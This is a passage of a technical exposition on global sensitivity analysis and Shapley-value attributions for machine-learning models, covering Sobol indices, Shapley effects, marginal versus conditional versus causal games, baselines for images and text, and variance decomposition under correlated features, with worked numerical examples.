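| Set S | σ²(S) | Closed | Total | Superset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
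| {1} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first-order indices are therefore 4/9, 1/9 and 0, and the total indices are 4/9, 5/9 and 4/9. Feature 3 shows why a user needs both. Learning x₃ changes the variance of the output to 13 if x₃ = 1 and to 5 if x₃ = −1. These average to 9, so learning x₃ alone does not reduce the variance on average. But if x₁ and x₂ are already known, the remaining variance is 4, and learning x₃ removes it.

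Da Veiga recommends reading the two indices together. The wider the gap between them, the more strongly the feature interacts with others. A feature with a low total index is unimportant, so the user can freeze it at a default value.

If we remove feature 3 by averaging over it, the model becomes 2x₁ + x₂ and its mean squared error is 4, the numerator of the total index. If we instead freeze x₃ at 1, the model becomes 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the error is 8. Freezing a feature at a randomly drawn value always doubles the error on average, because two independent draws from a distribution differ, in mean square, by twice its variance. A poorly chosen default value can increase the error even more.

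Herren and colleagues describe Hooker's "L2 cost of exclusion", the mean squared error from deleting the component f_S along with every component whose set contains S. Because the components are orthogonal, this equals the superset measure. They suggest using it to decide which interactions to keep when computing local Shapley values. Their procedure follows a search Hooker designed, which goes through the sets in order of size and stops when the components collected so far account for a chosen share of the variance. In the running example, single features account for 5/9 of the variance, and the pair {2, 3} accounts for the rest. If the search never stops early, the user learns that interactions among many features matter and that a fast approximation may be poor.

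### What the indices guarantee

All these indices are sums of variances, so none can be negative. The first-order indices leave out the interactions, so they add up to at most 1. The total indices count a component of k features k times, so they add up to at least 1. In the running example the sums are 5/9 and 13/9. Both sums are 1 if the model has no interactions.

If the total index of feature i is zero, the output does not depend on that feature, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. This is because the variance remaining after we fix all the other features is zero on average. Since a variance is never negative, it must be zero for almost every setting of the other features. A first-order index of zero does not guarantee that the output is independent of the feature, as feature 3 shows.

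A feature with a total index of zero can still affect a network's output, because the index ignores any set of inputs that has probability zero under the distribution the user chose. Suppose a network responds to a certain pixel only when the pixel is brighter than it ever is in that distribution. The pixel's total index is zero, but the output still changes if someone feeds the network images in which the pixel is that bright.

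### The Shapley effect

The first-order indices usually leave part of the variance unassigned, and the total indices usually assign some of it more than once. Art Owen's proposal was to divide the variance with the game

v(S) = Var(F_S)

which gives a coalition the variance its features explain. Its Shapley values are the Shapley effects. According to Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, statisticians had been averaging over orderings in the same way since 1980 to divide the R² of a linear regression.

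With independent features, the Shapley effects take one line to derive. We already know that Var(F_S) is the sum of σ²(T) over every T inside S. Dividends are the only numbers that add up to v(S) in this way for every S, so the dividends of this game are the component variances. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally, and therefore

Shapley effect of i = the sum of σ²(S)/|S| over every S that contains i

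In the running example, Shapley effects divide the interaction variance of 4 equally between features 2 and 3. The effects are therefore 4 for feature 1, 1 + 2 = 3 for feature 2, and 0 + 2 = 2 for feature 3, or 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 of the total variance.

Owen also proved that each feature's Shapley share lies between its first-order and total indices. All three measures include σ²({i}) in full. For an interaction S that involves feature i, the first-order index includes none of σ²(S), the Shapley effect includes a fraction 1/|S| of it, and the total index includes all of it. If a model has no interactions beyond pairs, the Shapley effect is the average of the two indices, so a user who has both can calculate it directly. With larger interactions, it falls below that average. For the product x₁x₂x₃, each feature has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3.

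Total Sobol indices and Shapley effects can rank features differently. In the running example, feature 2 has the largest total index because it takes part in every term except 2x₁, but feature 1 has the largest Shapley effect.

Local attributions do not always obey the same bounds, because their dividends can be negative. In the model 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), feature 1 adds nothing on its own and removing it from the full input changes nothing, yet its Shapley value is 2/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) proves that the bounds hold for attributions against a fixed baseline when every dividend is nonnegative.

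We could also have started from the total indices, using a second game whose value for S is the variance that remains, on average, when we know every feature outside S. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) showed that this game has the same Shapley values as the first. When feature i joins a coalition in the second game, it adds what it would add in the first game by joining all the other features still outside that coalition. Reversing every ordering therefore turns one calculation into the other, and the Shapley values match because they average over all orderings.

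The four Shapley axioms still determine this division uniquely when we apply them only to variance games of independent features, even though the uniqueness theorem can fail on a restricted class of games. The proof uses multiples c·u_T of the unanimity games. For any positive c, √c times the product of the features in T has the variance game c·u_T when the features are independent and equal to ±1. Every variance game of independent features is a sum of such games, so the proof still holds.

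Owen and Prieur point out that relabelling a feature's values one-to-one leaves its Shapley effect unchanged, because the relabelled feature carries the same information. For example, income has the same Shapley effect whether it is entered in dollars or as a logarithm, provided the function from income to output stays the same. Transforming the output does change the Shapley effects. If the output in the running example is a logit, the Shapley shares are about 44%, 33% and 22%, while for the resulting probability they are about 44%, 32% and 24%.

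When features are dependent, the Shapley effect can credit a feature the network ignores because that feature is correlated with one the network uses. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) considers this undesirable.

### From local Shapley values to Shapley effects

A user who has already computed local Shapley values for many inputs might hope to get the Shapley effects from them. As we saw earlier, averaging them does not work, but taking their covariance with the output does:

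Shapley effect of i / Var(f) = Cov(φᵢ(X), f(X)) / Var(f)

The local Shapley value of feature i at a random input X, φᵢ(X), is the sum of f_S(X)/|S| over every set S that contains i. Since f_S is uncorrelated with every other component of f, its covariance with f is its own variance, σ²(S). The covariance of φᵢ with f is therefore the sum of σ²(S)/|S| over every S that contains i, which is the Shapley effect.

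In the running example, the local values are φ₁ = 2x₁, φ₂ = x₂ + x₂x₃ and φ₃ = x₂x₃. Their covariances with f are 4, 3 and 2, where the 3 is the sum of 1 from x₂ and 2 from x₂x₃. In practice, each covariance can be computed from the feature's column of attributions and the column of predictions, without running the network again. The inputs must come from the same distribution that fills in the absent features.

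Averaging the squared or absolute local values gives different results, although it also stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order index × 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total index × 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Shapley effect | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Average squared local value | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Average absolute local value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

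Averaging the squared Shapley values gives each feature in S a share of σ²(S)/|S|², whereas the Shapley effect gives it σ²(S)/|S|. The squares therefore understate interactions, especially those among more features. The missing 2 in the table comes from the covariance between φ₂ and φ₃, which is 1 and appears twice in the variance of their sum. Averaging absolute Shapley values makes features 2 and 3 look equally important, although only feature 2 has an effect of its own.

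We can also derive the covariance another way. At every input, the local Shapley values add up to the prediction minus its average, so we can treat them as d random quantities with a known sum. In the game where a coalition's value is the variance of the sum of its members' quantities, a single member's dividend is its variance, and a pair's dividend is twice their covariance. Splitting each dividend equally among its members gives each member its covariance with the whole sum. Owen and Prieur mention this rule and cite *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) for it. The rule can produce negative shares in general, but not here, because the covariances are Shapley effects, which are never negative.

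Squaring gives the right answer if we do it before computing Shapley values. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* uses the local game (F_S(x) − average prediction)². Averaging this game over all inputs gives the variance game, so by linearity, averaging its Shapley values gives the Shapley effects. At (1, 1, 1) in the running example, the values are about 8.7, 9.7 and 6.7. At (1, 1, −1) they are about 3.3, 0.3 and −2.7, so values at a single input can be negative, although their averages never are.

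The Shapley effects do not determine how much each input point contributes to them, so these numbers are only one possible breakdown. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the variance game as an average of different local games, in which a coalition's value is minus the squared distance between F_S(x) and the full prediction f(x). The averaged game changes only by a constant, so the Shapley effects stay the same. But at (1, 1, 1) the local values are now about 11.3, 10.3 and 3.3, which reverses the order of features 1 and 2.

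### Linear in the game but not in the model

The Shapley effect satisfies the linearity axiom for sums of games, but the effects for a sum of two models need not be the sums of their effects. For example, if x₁ is ±1 as before, the models f = x₁ and g = −x₁ each have a variance of 1, all of it due to feature 1, so their effects for that feature add up to 2. But f + g is zero everywhere, so its Shapley effects are zero.

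This happens because variance is quadratic. Writing G_S for the averages of g, we have

Var(F_S + G_S) = Var(F_S) + Var(G_S) + 2 Cov(F_S, G_S)

so the variance game of f + g contains a cross term that neither model's own game contains. The effects add up if this term vanishes for every coalition, for example when the two models use disjoint sets of independent features. Doubling a model quadruples its Shapley effects, though their shares stay the same.

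This problem arises in practice with ensembles. Suppose one network computes 2x₁ + x₂ and another computes −2x₁ + x₂. Feature 1 accounts for 80% of the variance of each, but the average of the two networks is x₂, which does not depend on feature 1. Averaging the members' variance shares would therefore assign feature 1 80% of the ensemble's variance, when its actual share is zero. Local Shapley values avoid this error because feature 1's values in the two networks, 2x₁ and −2x₁, average to zero. Variance shares for an ensemble can be computed by averaging the members' local values for each feature, then taking the covariance of each average with the ensemble's output.

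### What variance shares leave out

Sobol indices and Shapley effects are shares of variance, so they do not show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. For example, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and −2x₁ + x₂ have identical Sobol indices and Shapley effects, although raising x₁ raises the first output and lowers the second. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, describe global sensitivity analysis as aggregating changes by their second moments, and squaring a change discards its direction.

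Variance shares also don't show how much a feature matters for an individual input. For example, a model might add a ±1 feature to five times a rare feature, which equals 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. The rare feature accounts for about 20% of the variance, but when it is present, its local Shapley value is 4.95, about five times the magnitude of the other feature's. A variance share would be a poor explanation for someone whose loan application was among that 1%. Borgonovo and colleagues make a similar point about insurance, where the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the portfolio.

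Variance is also only one way to describe how a distribution changes. In the running example, fixing x₃ never changes the average output, so its first-order index is zero, but it changes which outputs are possible: ±1 and ±5 when x₃ = 1, and ±1 and ±3 when x₃ = −1. Some sensitivity indices compare the whole output distribution before and after fixing a feature, so they would reflect this change. Most of them lack a decomposition into components like the one for variance, which makes interactions between features hard to interpret. Da Veiga proves that two indices based on kernels have such a decomposition, and that the Sobol indices are a special case.

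### Outputs that change over time

Some networks predict a whole curve, such as a patient's blood lactate over the next 24 hours. The simplest approach is to compute Sobol indices separately for each hour. Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* that this treats neighbouring hours as unrelated and offers no principled way to combine the hourly results. Sensitivity analysts have extended the indices by replacing the variance at one time with covariances between times.

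The way we combine the hours can reverse the ranking of the features. Suppose a network predicts x₁ + 2x₂ for the first hour and x₁ − x₂ for the second, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we add the variances of the two hours, feature 1 contributes 1 + 1 = 2 and feature 2 contributes 4 + 1 = 5, so feature 2 has 5/7 of the variance. If we also include the covariances between the hours, we get the variance of the summed forecast, 2x₁ + x₂, and feature 1 has 4/5 of it. The right choice depends on whether the user cares about each hour or about the total over both.

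Indices for a single hour can be negative when they include covariances with other hours. For the second hour, feature 1 contributes 1 + 1 = 2 and feature 2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1, out of a total of 1. The guarantee of nonnegative shares covers variances but not covariances between different hours.

Langbein and colleagues let the user choose a kernel, a function that sets how much each time counts in the explanation of another. They prove that, for local predictions, if one feature's standalone effect is at least as large as another's at every time, it remains at least as large under any nonnegative kernel. This is not guaranteed in general for variances, so a ranking of features by their share of a curve's variance is hard to interpret without the kernel that produced it.

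## Deciding what it means for a feature to be absent

Every Shapley value depends on the rule for filling in absent features. The usual rules often agree when features are independent, but real features rarely are, and the rules can then produce very different explanations of the same prediction. Some rules even assign credit to a feature that the network never uses.

### Three games

Let x be the input to explain, S the coalition of present features, and R the absent ones. The baseline game replaces the absent features with fixed reference values b:

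v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The marginal game replaces them with values from a random input X, drawn without regard to the present features, and averages the outputs (E stands for the average):

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional game averages only over inputs that match x on the present features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, mentions a model whose features include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. For a licence holder, if the licence feature is present and age is absent, the marginal game combines the licence with everyone's ages, including children's, while the conditional game uses only the ages of licence holders.

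Many papers call the marginal game "interventional" and the conditional game "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional game but approximated it with the marginal one, assuming that features are independent.

Under that assumption, the two games are identical because the present features carry no information about the absent ones. For a linear model, the marginal game also equals the baseline game whose reference values are the features' averages, even if the features are dependent. So all three games agree for a linear model with independent features. They also agree in the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃, if the baseline is (0, 0, 0), because the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages.

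The games separate once the features are dependent. Keep the same f, but suppose that x₃ always equals x₂ in the data. The Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are then:

| Absent features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Baseline (−1, −1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Marginal, drawn together | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
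| Conditional | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

The totals differ because the prediction of 5 is compared with different starting points. In the data, x₂x₃ is always 1, so the average prediction is 2. In the marginal game with absent features drawn together, adding feature 3 first breaks the match between x₂ and x₃ and lowers the average by 2. Adding it after feature 2 restores the match and raises the average by 2. The two changes average to zero, so feature 3's Shapley value is zero. In the conditional game, learning either feature reveals the other, so they share the credit equally.

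The two marginal rows differ in where the absent values come from. We can take them all from one input, which preserves the dependence among them, or draw each from a different input. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that these choices give different attributions because they change the average prediction.

### The axioms apply to the game

Each row of the table is the only attribution that satisfies the four Shapley axioms for its own game. The uniqueness theorem applies only once the coalition values are fixed, so it can't be used to choose the game. Users, however, tend to read the axioms as guarantees about the model, and take the null-player axiom to mean that a feature the network ignores will receive zero.

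Sundararajan and Najmi show how this reading fails, using the model f(x) = x₂², which ignores x₁. Almost all inputs are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal proportion, so the average output is about 2.5. Very rarely, the input is (5, 5) and the output is 25, so the attributions to x₁ and x₂ for that input must sum to about 22.5.

In the conditional game, learning either that x₁ = 5 or that x₂ = 5 identifies the rare input and raises the average output from 2.5 to 25. Whichever feature joins first receives all 22.5 of the increase, so each has a Shapley value of 11.25. The null-player axiom still holds because x₁ is not a null player: adding it to the empty coalition changes the coalition's value. The unused-feature property fails because x₁ receives credit even though f does not use it. In the marginal game, x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives the full 22.5.

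They also argue that conditional values violate linearity, using an example that adds a second model, x₁, to the first. They explain each model using only the feature it depends on, so x₂ receives 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from their sum. If both features are players in both games, x₂ receives 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The violation comes from changing the set of players, though this can easily happen when someone explains each tree of an ensemble using only the features in that tree.

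A feature's conditional Shapley value can also fall when increasing the feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f(x) = 100x₁ + x₂ with three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feature 2's value falls from about 16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1), even though the output rises. This happens because x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1, which adds 100 to the output, while x₂ = 1 leaves x₁ uncertain.

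Symmetry can also hold for the game but fail for the model, even when the features are independent. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 or 2, but x₁ = 2 is common and x₂ = 2 is rare. At (2, 2), feature 2 receives more credit than feature 1, although both play the same role in the formula. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction. This seems right, because the user asked why the prediction differs from the average, and feature 2 is further from its average than feature 1.

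### Unused features in the diabetes data

Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional values on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten features per patient. They predicted disease progression with a lasso regression, a linear model whose fitting procedure sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The conditional game still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven features, whereas the baseline game gave them zero.

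Some of this comes from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional game, by averaging over patients who matched the input exactly. Continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If every value in an input is unique in the data, the first feature to join identifies the patient and receives the whole difference. Each feature is equally likely to be first, so all of them receive the same attribution, whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would therefore make all ten attributions identical. They also tried accepting matches within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the attributions changed with the width, and they had no clear way to choose it.

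Better estimates would not remove the problem. Rozenfeld works out the exact conditional values for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Provided the average of each feature is a linear function of the other, as it is for jointly Gaussian features,

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model does not use feature 1 (β₁ = 0), the feature's attribution is still ρβ₂x₁/2. For example, if the correlation ρ is 0.8 and feature 1 is one standard deviation above its mean, its attribution is 0.4β₂.

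### Three requirements that cannot all hold

It is natural to hope for a rule that avoids impossible inputs and also gives unused features nothing. No such rule can satisfy efficiency for every model and every data distribution. Suppose we require the following:

1. The attributions depend on the model only through its outputs on inputs that occur in the data.
2. A feature that never changes the model's output receives zero.
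3. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and compare the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂. Their outputs are the same on every input that occurs, so by the first requirement they have the same attributions. Feature 2 is unused in f, so it must receive zero for both models. Feature 1 is unused in g, so it must also receive zero for both. But at (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so by the third requirement the attributions must add up to 1/2, which contradicts their both being zero.

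The proof doesn't use symmetry, linearity or the Shapley formula, so averaging marginal contributions differently does not avoid the result. The conditional game violates the second requirement because at (1, 1) it gives each feature 1/4 for both f and g. The marginal game gives 1/2 to feature 1 for f and 1/2 to feature 2 for g, but it violates the first requirement because it runs the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

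A list of inputs and predictions is not enough to tell f from g, but someone with access to the model can do so by running it on (1, 0). This may be worth doing, since f and g will behave differently if the two features later stop being equal, perhaps because a sensor fails.

The contradiction arises only if some combinations of features are impossible. If every combination has some chance of occurring, two models that agree on all possible inputs agree everywhere, and the marginal game can satisfy all three requirements. The marginal game may still rely heavily on combinations so rare that the network saw hardly any of them in training.

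### Marginal against conditional values

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal game on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers fed into the model. Changing the education input leaves the income input as it was, even though changing a person's actual education may change their income. The inputs are the only causes of the output, so we can find the effect of those in S by setting them to x_S and drawing the others from their usual joint distribution. The average output is then v(S) in the marginal game. This does not require knowing how the actual features affect one another.

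On this view, SHAP's theory was wrong but its approximation gave the right values, so approximating the theory more closely would make the attributions worse. Janzing and colleagues ran experiments with linear models, taking αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as feature j's true contribution, where αⱼ is its coefficient. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did, on simulated data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. But for a linear model, this "true contribution" is the marginal Shapley value by definition. The experiments therefore show how much marginal and conditional values can differ, but cannot settle which one a user should want.

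The main objection to marginal values is that they can rely on impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues point out that mixing features from different people can produce someone who finished school before being born, or a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. A model's output for such a person may be meaningless, and they argue that users cannot trust an explanation based on it.

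Mase and colleagues describe two methods designed to stay closer to the data. Aas, Jullum and Løland estimate the conditional game by giving more weight to observed inputs that lie near x on the present features, using a distance that accounts for correlations. Frye and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the data, to generate values for the absent features. Mase and colleagues object that both methods can still produce combinations nobody has observed, and that the autoencoder method uses one black box to explain another.

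Rozenfeld has a more basic objection to conditional values. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two calculations. One credits feature 1 with everything it reveals about feature 2, as if feature 1 caused feature 2, and the other does the reverse. He concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and recommends against it whenever features are correlated. This is a good argument against reading conditional values as effects, but a less convincing one against computing them, because they also have a non-causal interpretation as measures of how much learning a feature changes our expectation of the prediction.

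Rozenfeld also mentions a compromise by Chen and colleagues, who recommend marginal values for being "true to the model" and conditional values for being "true to the data". The proof above supports some division of this kind. An unused feature should receive zero if the user wants to know which inputs the network responds to, though the user then has to accept unnatural inputs. The same feature can deserve credit if the user wants to know what it reveals about the prediction.

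### Using what causes what

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that interventions are the right starting point, but they intervene on the features in the world and not on the numbers in the program. Their game is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do", in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the features in S and letting everything they cause respond. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature to freezing does not make it winter.

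They compare several kinds of Shapley value on the model f(x) = βx₂, which uses only feature 2. The features have mean zero and satisfy E[X₂ | x₁] = αx₁. The data look the same in every case, but the causal structure differs. The table shows how much credit the unused feature 1 receives, as a multiple of αβx₁. Feature 2 receives the rest of βx₂.

| Shapley value | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Common cause | Each affects the other |
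| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Causal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asymmetric causal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orderings where causes join before their effects. The root cause then receives all the credit for its indirect effect. Because the original version uses the conditional game, it also credits feature 1 when the two features merely share a common cause. Heskes and colleagues correct this by combining the same restricted orderings with their causal game.

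Restricting the orderings gives up symmetry and can make the values unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2 but has no causal effect on it, the asymmetric values become 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2. The other kinds of Shapley value don't change.

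Their main example is a tree-based model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, even though 13°C is cold for October and warm for December. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, so they explained the two days differently. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on season.

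Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the sensible one, and it probably is for a person planning bike rentals. The marginal explanation is better for an engineer checking what the model computes, since that computation doesn't depend on whether season affects temperature. The earlier conflict also applies to causal values. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ and the two are always equal. At (1, 1), the causal values are 1/2 and 0 for f(x) = x₁ but 1/4 and 1/4 for g(x) = x₂. They give x₁ credit in g, which doesn't use it, and distinguishing f from g this way requires running the models on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

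The causal game also requires more information from the user. For Heskes and colleagues' version, the user has to supply a partial ordering of the features and judge, for each group of features with no order among them, whether a common cause or mutual influence explains their dependence. Jung and colleagues' do-Shapley values use the same kind of intervention with a full causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. They can explain an outcome in the world as well as a model's prediction, and the graph can include variables that the model does not take as input.

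Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate do-Shapley values with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When education is the only present feature, the marginal game ignores the effect of education on seniority. The conditional game includes that effect but also changes the person's age, even though education doesn't affect age. The do-Shapley game changes seniority but not age.

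Computing do-Shapley values has been laborious because each of the 2ᵈ coalitions can need its own formula for turning an intervention into averages over observed data. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model of all the variables and simulate each intervention in it. This still requires the correct causal graph and data that can determine the effect of every intervention. They also assume that every combination of values has positive probability, which rules out two features that are always equal. Their method is sensitive to mistakes in the graph, so a user who is guessing at the causes may be better off with marginal Shapley values, whose assumptions are easier to state.

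### Using only observed inputs

Mase and colleagues avoid impossible inputs by using only observed ones. For each feature, the user decides which values count as similar, for instance ages in the same bracket. The value of a coalition S is the model's average prediction over the observed inputs that are similar to x on every feature in S. They call this group of inputs a cohort and the resulting attributions cohort Shapley values. If the user sorts every feature into fixed categories, the cohort game is the conditional game for the categorised data.

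When features are dependent, a feature that the function does not use can receive credit. For example, let f(x) = x₁ − 2x₂, with three binary features and all eight combinations equally common. At (0, 0, 0) the cohort Shapley values are −0.5, 1 and 0. If (1, 1, 0) becomes impossible and the other seven combinations remain equally common, the values change to about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The third feature receives credit because x₃ = 0 rules out the case where x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

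Mase and colleagues regard credit for unused features as an advantage when checking for unfairness. They studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. COMPAS does not take race as an input, and its formula is secret. Cohort Shapley needs neither the formula nor new predictions, and they included race as an additional feature. Race raised the predicted risk for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant.

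This shows that the predictions are associated with race even after the Shapley calculation accounts for the other recorded features. It does not show that COMPAS infers race, or that changing a defendant's recorded race would change the score. Mase and colleagues also applied the method to the actual outcome minus the prediction. On average, race contributed −0.036 to this difference for Black defendants, who reoffended less than predicted, and 0.054 for White defendants, who reoffended more. They caution that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

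Cohort Shapley shares the weaknesses of the conditional game. If the user defines similarity too narrowly, each cohort shrinks to a single input and the features receive equal credit, as in the diabetes data. Closely related features also share credit, so adding a proxy for race can make race look less important. Mase and colleagues accept having to define similarity because others can then inspect and dispute the definition.

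### Reference images, masked tokens and unnatural inputs

For images and text, the baseline game is often the easiest to compute, but choosing the baseline is hard. A feature that equals its baseline value always receives zero attribution, because replacing it changes nothing. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels receive no credit, even if the network identifies a crow by its black feathers.

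The same property can be useful, for example in explaining a refused loan. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over randomly drawn baselines, which gives the marginal game.

Image baselines can fail by leaving some of the original information in place or by adding something new. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large shapes visible. Grey or black patches can create edges that the network responds to. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured both failures using the dividends of the masked images. A low score in the table means that masking removed most of the original interactions and created few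 new ones.

| Images | Zero | Average | Blurred | Conditional | Learned baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Average values were the best of the simple baselines for digits and the worst for photographs, so a choice that works on one data set may not work on another. Ren and colleagues' own method learns its baseline by searching for values that simplify the dividends, so the learned baseline's low scores are not independent evidence that it represents absence better.

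They also give an example of what they call incorrect baseline values. The function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) equals w at (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), each feature receives w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), x₁ receives −w and x₂ receives 0. The first explanation is simpler, but the second correctly divides the drop from 2w, the function's value at (1, 1), to w. The second is wrong only if the user meant (2, 3) to be the state in which both features are absent.

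Text has no obvious zero value to represent an absent token. Deleting a token shifts the positions of all later ones and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. We can instead replace the token with a special mask symbol, which serves as a baseline value. A network trained with this symbol may have learned to treat it as a gap, but for any other network it is an unfamiliar token.

A third option is to replace absent words with samples from a language model, which approximates the conditional game. In "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the words "but" and "enjoyable" suggest that the missing word is negative, so the language model would probably replace "bad" with "poor" or "weak", and the sentiment score would hardly change. "Bad" would then receive little credit when added last, even if the sentiment network relies on it heavily.

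Unnatural inputs are a problem because training hardly constrains what a network does with them. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Then f(x) = x₁ and h(x) = 11x₁ − 10x₂ make identical predictions on all the data, but at (1, 1) the marginal values are 1/2 and 0 for f and 5.5 and −5 for h. If we train a linear model on such data by gradient descent, both weights receive the same updates, so the difference between them keeps its random initial value.

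The large values for h are accurate, because changing x₁ alone would change its output by 11, but they matter only if x₁ can change alone. The conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models, so an engineer relying on them would miss this fragility. Someone can also exploit evaluation on inputs outside the data to hide a feature's influence. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues (2020) in which a model that was unfair on real inputs passed as fair because of its predictions on synthetic ones.

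## Dividing a variance when features depend on each other

When features are independent, the functional ANOVA components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output and Sobol indices are shares of that variance. Dependence between features makes the components correlated, and their variances no longer add up to the output variance.

When features are correlated, a feature that the model does not use can still explain much of the output's variance. Let x₁ and x₂ be jointly normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r = 0.9, and let the model be f(x) = x₁. The output has variance 1, and the model does not use x₂. But the mean of x₁ given x₂ is r·x₂, so x₂ explains r² = 0.81 of the variance.

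### What correlation breaks

If we average and subtract as before, now conditioning on the present features, the components are

f₁ = x₁, f₂ = 0.9x₂, f₁₂ = x₁ − x₁ − 0.9x₂ = −0.9x₂

The three terms still add up to x₁, but x₂ now has an effect of its own and an "interaction" that cancels it. The terms have variances of 1, 0.81 and 0.81, which sum to 2.62, and their covariances contribute −1.62. Owen and Prieur show the same thing for any linear function of two correlated normal features.

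The first-order indices are 1 and 0.81, which add up to 1.81. The total indices are 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for x₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂. Each feature's total index is smaller than its first-order index, which cannot happen with independent features, so the difference between the two no longer measures interactions. If we compute the interaction's index as the explained variance left over after the two first-order indices, we get 1 − 1 − 0.81 = −0.81.

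Each index still measures something different. The total index of x₁ is only 0.19 because x₂ is a good substitute for predicting the output. This low value does not justify freezing x₁ at its mean, which would make the output constant and give an error of 1. If the two features were exact copies, both total indices would be zero, and a user could drop either feature but not both when predicting the output.

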